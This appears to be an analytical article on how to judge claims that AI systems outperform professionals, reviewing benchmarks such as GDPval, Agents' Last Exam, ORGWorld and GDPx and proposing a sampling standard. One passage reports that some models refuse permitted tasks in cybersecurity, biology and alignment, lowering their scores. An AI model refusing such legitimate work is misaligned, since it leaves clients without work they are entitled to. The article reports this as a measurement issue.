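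An employer may not need an AI system to outperform professionals on every kind of task. Slightly worse work can be a bargain at a tenth of the price, but a system that does better on 99 kinds of task and regularly deletes customer records on the hundredth is useless without supervision. A list of the tasks on which the AI does worse, and how badly it does on each, can therefore be more useful than either percentage.

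Another problem with weighting by hours is that the hours change once people start using AI. If the developer hands over the 58 kinds of task that the AI wins in the first two rows, 69% of the original hours remain. The AI wins on tasks that fill about 14 of those 69 percentage points, or 20% of the remaining job. Its score has fallen from 45% to 20% even though it does every task as well as before. Anyone making a claim weighted by hours should therefore state when researchers measured the hours and how much AI the professionals were already using.

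### Four attempts at a broad test

GDPval makes the most direct comparison with professionals. Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP) and chose the mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay in each. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work. This covers a lot of economically important work, but selecting by total pay tends to leave out small occupations such as librarians.

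Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% rate of wins and ties comes from only 220 of the 1,320 tasks, or five per occupation. Even if those five were drawn at random, winning all of them would show only that a model wins at least 55% of that occupation's tasks. The graders may also have recognised some of the AI work, since Grok sometimes referred to itself by name and OpenAI's models used many dashes.

That result dates from 2025 and is a poor guide to current models. OpenAI reported no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026).

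The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) takes its tasks from the freelance website Upwork. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes it as about 250 projects, each worth hours or days of work, with human experts as graders. Clients pay for jobs like these, which makes the index unusually realistic. But they use freelance websites for work that they can describe in an advertisement and that ends with a delivery, so maintaining a program for years or supervising a team is unlikely to appear there. By Sun and colleagues' count, the index covers 14 of 55 digital industries and GDPval covers 16.

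Agents' Last Exam covers all 55, which Sun and colleagues derived from O*NET and the official US classification of occupations. More than 250 experts contributed projects they had already completed, many of which had taken them days or weeks. The collection has 1,490 tasks, most of them private to keep the answers from leaking. The main results come from a public set of 152, and the best system was GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, which completed 24.0% of them. Its results by level of difficulty were:

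| Level | Tasks | Fully correct | Average score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0% | 11.2% |

The system earned almost two-thirds of the available marks on the easiest level but finished little more than a third of the tasks. The 0% on the hardest level is partly because Sun and colleagues used that level for the tasks that most agents failed. They also stopped each run after five hours.

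The results compare AI systems only with one another. The experts' finished projects served as answer keys, but nobody gave a new group of professionals the same instructions and five hours, so a professional might also score far below 100%. The systems tested are also no longer the best available, as OpenAI reports a state-of-the-art result on Agents' Last Exam for GPT-6 Astra.

The exam covers 55 industries, but Sun and colleagues accept a task only if its result can be checked against a reference or clear criteria. For example, they would reject "design a role-playing game with monsters" but accept reproducing an existing game, because a program can compare the copy with the original. This rule leaves out deciding what would make a game worth playing, which is a large part of a designer's job. The exam can therefore show how well AI does at checkable work, but a perfect score would not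 show that it does better than people across any one of these industries.

*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tests agents on a whole working day as a single task. Each of its 56 simulated companies has nine business systems, a handbook and 15 colleagues. Over nine simulated hours, the agent handles routine duties and a project that depends on other departments, while new events keep changing its priorities. It passes only if it completes everything required and does nothing forbidden. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon passed 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models passed fewer than 20%.

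With only 56 days, the 95% range for Fable 5.2's score of 69.6% runs from about 57% to 80%. All-or-nothing grading also makes a fairly reliable worker look worse than it is. If a day has 20 duties, an agent that gets each one right 98% of the time will complete 0.98²⁰, or 67%, of its days. A person who gets each one right 99% of the time will complete 82%. Wong's abstract gives no human score, so Fable 5.2's result could be better or worse than a typical employee's.

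The office is also simpler than a real one. *CoworkerBench* (2026) notes that ORGWorld's colleagues follow prewritten scripts. A script can make a colleague slow to reply or unaware of a fact, but a real client may change his mind after seeing the first draft, or ask for one thing when he needs another.

### Whether a test should follow the economy

In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the AI and chip industries, consider it a mistake to choose fields for test tasks by share of GDP or from O*NET's categories. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where very capable models earn back their high cost, and they argue that much other work doesn't justify paying for the best model.

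The GDPx benchmark has 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and software engineering. It deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% when the benchmark appeared at the start of November 2026. By November 26, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4% (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026).

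Safety filters lower these scores because some models refuse tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Kan and colleagues therefore also published a ranking that leaves out those three fields and gives partial credit in law and finance. They consider either ranking defensible. The main ranking seems more appropriate for a comparison with professionals, since a client still needs somebody to do the work when the system refuses. The second ranking is better for judging what the models can do when they don't refuse.

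The objection to easy tasks makes sense for tracking the progress of the best models, because a task that every model can do doesn't show which model is better. But a claim of general superiority has to cover easy and poorly paid tasks too, because professionals do them. A benchmark that selects fields by how much AI is likely to earn there cannot support such a claim, whichever side scores higher. GDPx would also need many more tasks, because its 206 tasks in 11 fields average about 19 per field.

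### "Jagged AGI" and the "growing chasm"

Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies entrepreneurship and writes about AI, came close to claiming general superiority for AI in November 2026. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that a person can do with a computer. He points out that this excludes physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs, where using a computer is only one of many tasks. He calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by this definition, or "Jagged AGI", because it still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks.

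His evidence comes from giving the model difficult projects in several fields. From a single prompt, it worked out how to control a tiny keyboard that had no public instructions and wrote six games for it. It also produced a business plan that would have impressed him if a team of his MBA students had written it. He stopped the experiment before the model tried to run the business, and he suspects it would have needed a few hours of human help a week.

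For another project, the model rebuilt a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Its first version was accurate but dull, and the next was childish. The model corrected each fault within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

These projects are more varied and open-ended than most benchmarks, and Mollick is well qualified to judge a business plan. But he chose the projects himself, and no expert attempted them under the same conditions. His definition is also weaker than the 95% standard. Read literally, "most" experts and "most" tasks could mean just over half of each, so a system could meet the definition and still do worse than professionals on nearly half of their computer work.

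Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, place more weight on the unevenness. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. This fits METR's finding that models did much worse on judgement tasks than on checkable work, and Epoch AI's finding, in tests on its own work, that no model met the standard for an employee on any task. ORGWorld and SWE-CoWork cannot settle whether this view is right, because they turn messy office work into something a program can check.

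The two positions agree that AI is very capable and uneven, but differ over how much its weak areas matter. A lapse of taste matters little if a person can fix it with one sentence of feedback, as Mollick often could. If nobody notices the lapse, or if the work consists mainly of judgements of taste, being excellent at everything else doesn't help much.

"Almost" and "growing" are also claims about distance, which benchmark scores measure badly. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that scores can usually show which system is better but not by how much. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets 4, but the scores don't show that he is 50% better. One extra point may be trivial on one test and a large advance on another. So if scores rise by 30 points on a coding benchmark and 10 on a writing benchmark, the gap may have grown or shrunk.

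This criticism is less serious for a comparison with professionals, which requires only knowing whether the AI or the professionals do better on each kind of task. Researchers could also use this comparison to test whether the gap between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks is growing, without measuring capability on a single scale. They would select kinds of task at random from each group and count each year how many the AI does better than professionals. If that share rose over two years from 60% to 90% for verifiable tasks and from 20% to 30% for open-ended ones, the gap would have grown from 40 to 60 percentage points.

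### A minimum standard

A claim that an AI system outperforms one occupation, such as software developers, should meet at least these conditions:

1. Researchers publish the task frame before the test, with the hours that professionals spend on each kind of task. People who do the job check it for gaps.
2. They test every kind on a short frame, or at least 59 random kinds on a long one. A kind that is expensive to grade stays in the draw, and experts grade it without knowing who did the work.
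3. For each kind, the system and several people who do that work for a living attempt enough new tasks to separate a real lead from chance. Both get the same deadline and the same opportunities to ask questions and revise. The professionals use their normal tools, and the report states whether these include AI.
4. The system wins on every kind drawn. If it loses on some, the researchers name them and claim only the share of kinds and hours that the results support.

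A team that tests only bug repair doesn't have to cover most kinds of task if it claims only that its system repairs bugs better than the professionals it tested.

Testing two or three occupations, or drawing tasks from one large pool, is not enough to show that AI systems outperform professionals in general. Wang and colleagues count 5,806 tasks that involve a computer across 743 occupations, or about eight per occupation. If an AI system won on 95% of these tasks and its losses fell at random, it would win on every task in only about 66% (0.95⁸) of occupations with eight tasks. Professionals would still be better at one or more tasks in the other third.

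So the sampling has to start with occupations. Researchers should draw at least 59 of the 743 occupations at random and test the system in each. If it meets the standard for a single occupation in all of them, researchers could conclude with 95% confidence that it outperforms professionals in at least 95% of the 743. The claim would cover only the computer work in those occupations, unless the test also included the physical tasks.

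A simple random draw of occupations gives librarians and software developers the same chance of selection, although the United States has about 12 times as many developers. This method suits a claim about most professions. For a claim about most professionals, researchers should make each occupation's chance of selection proportional to the number of people who work in it.
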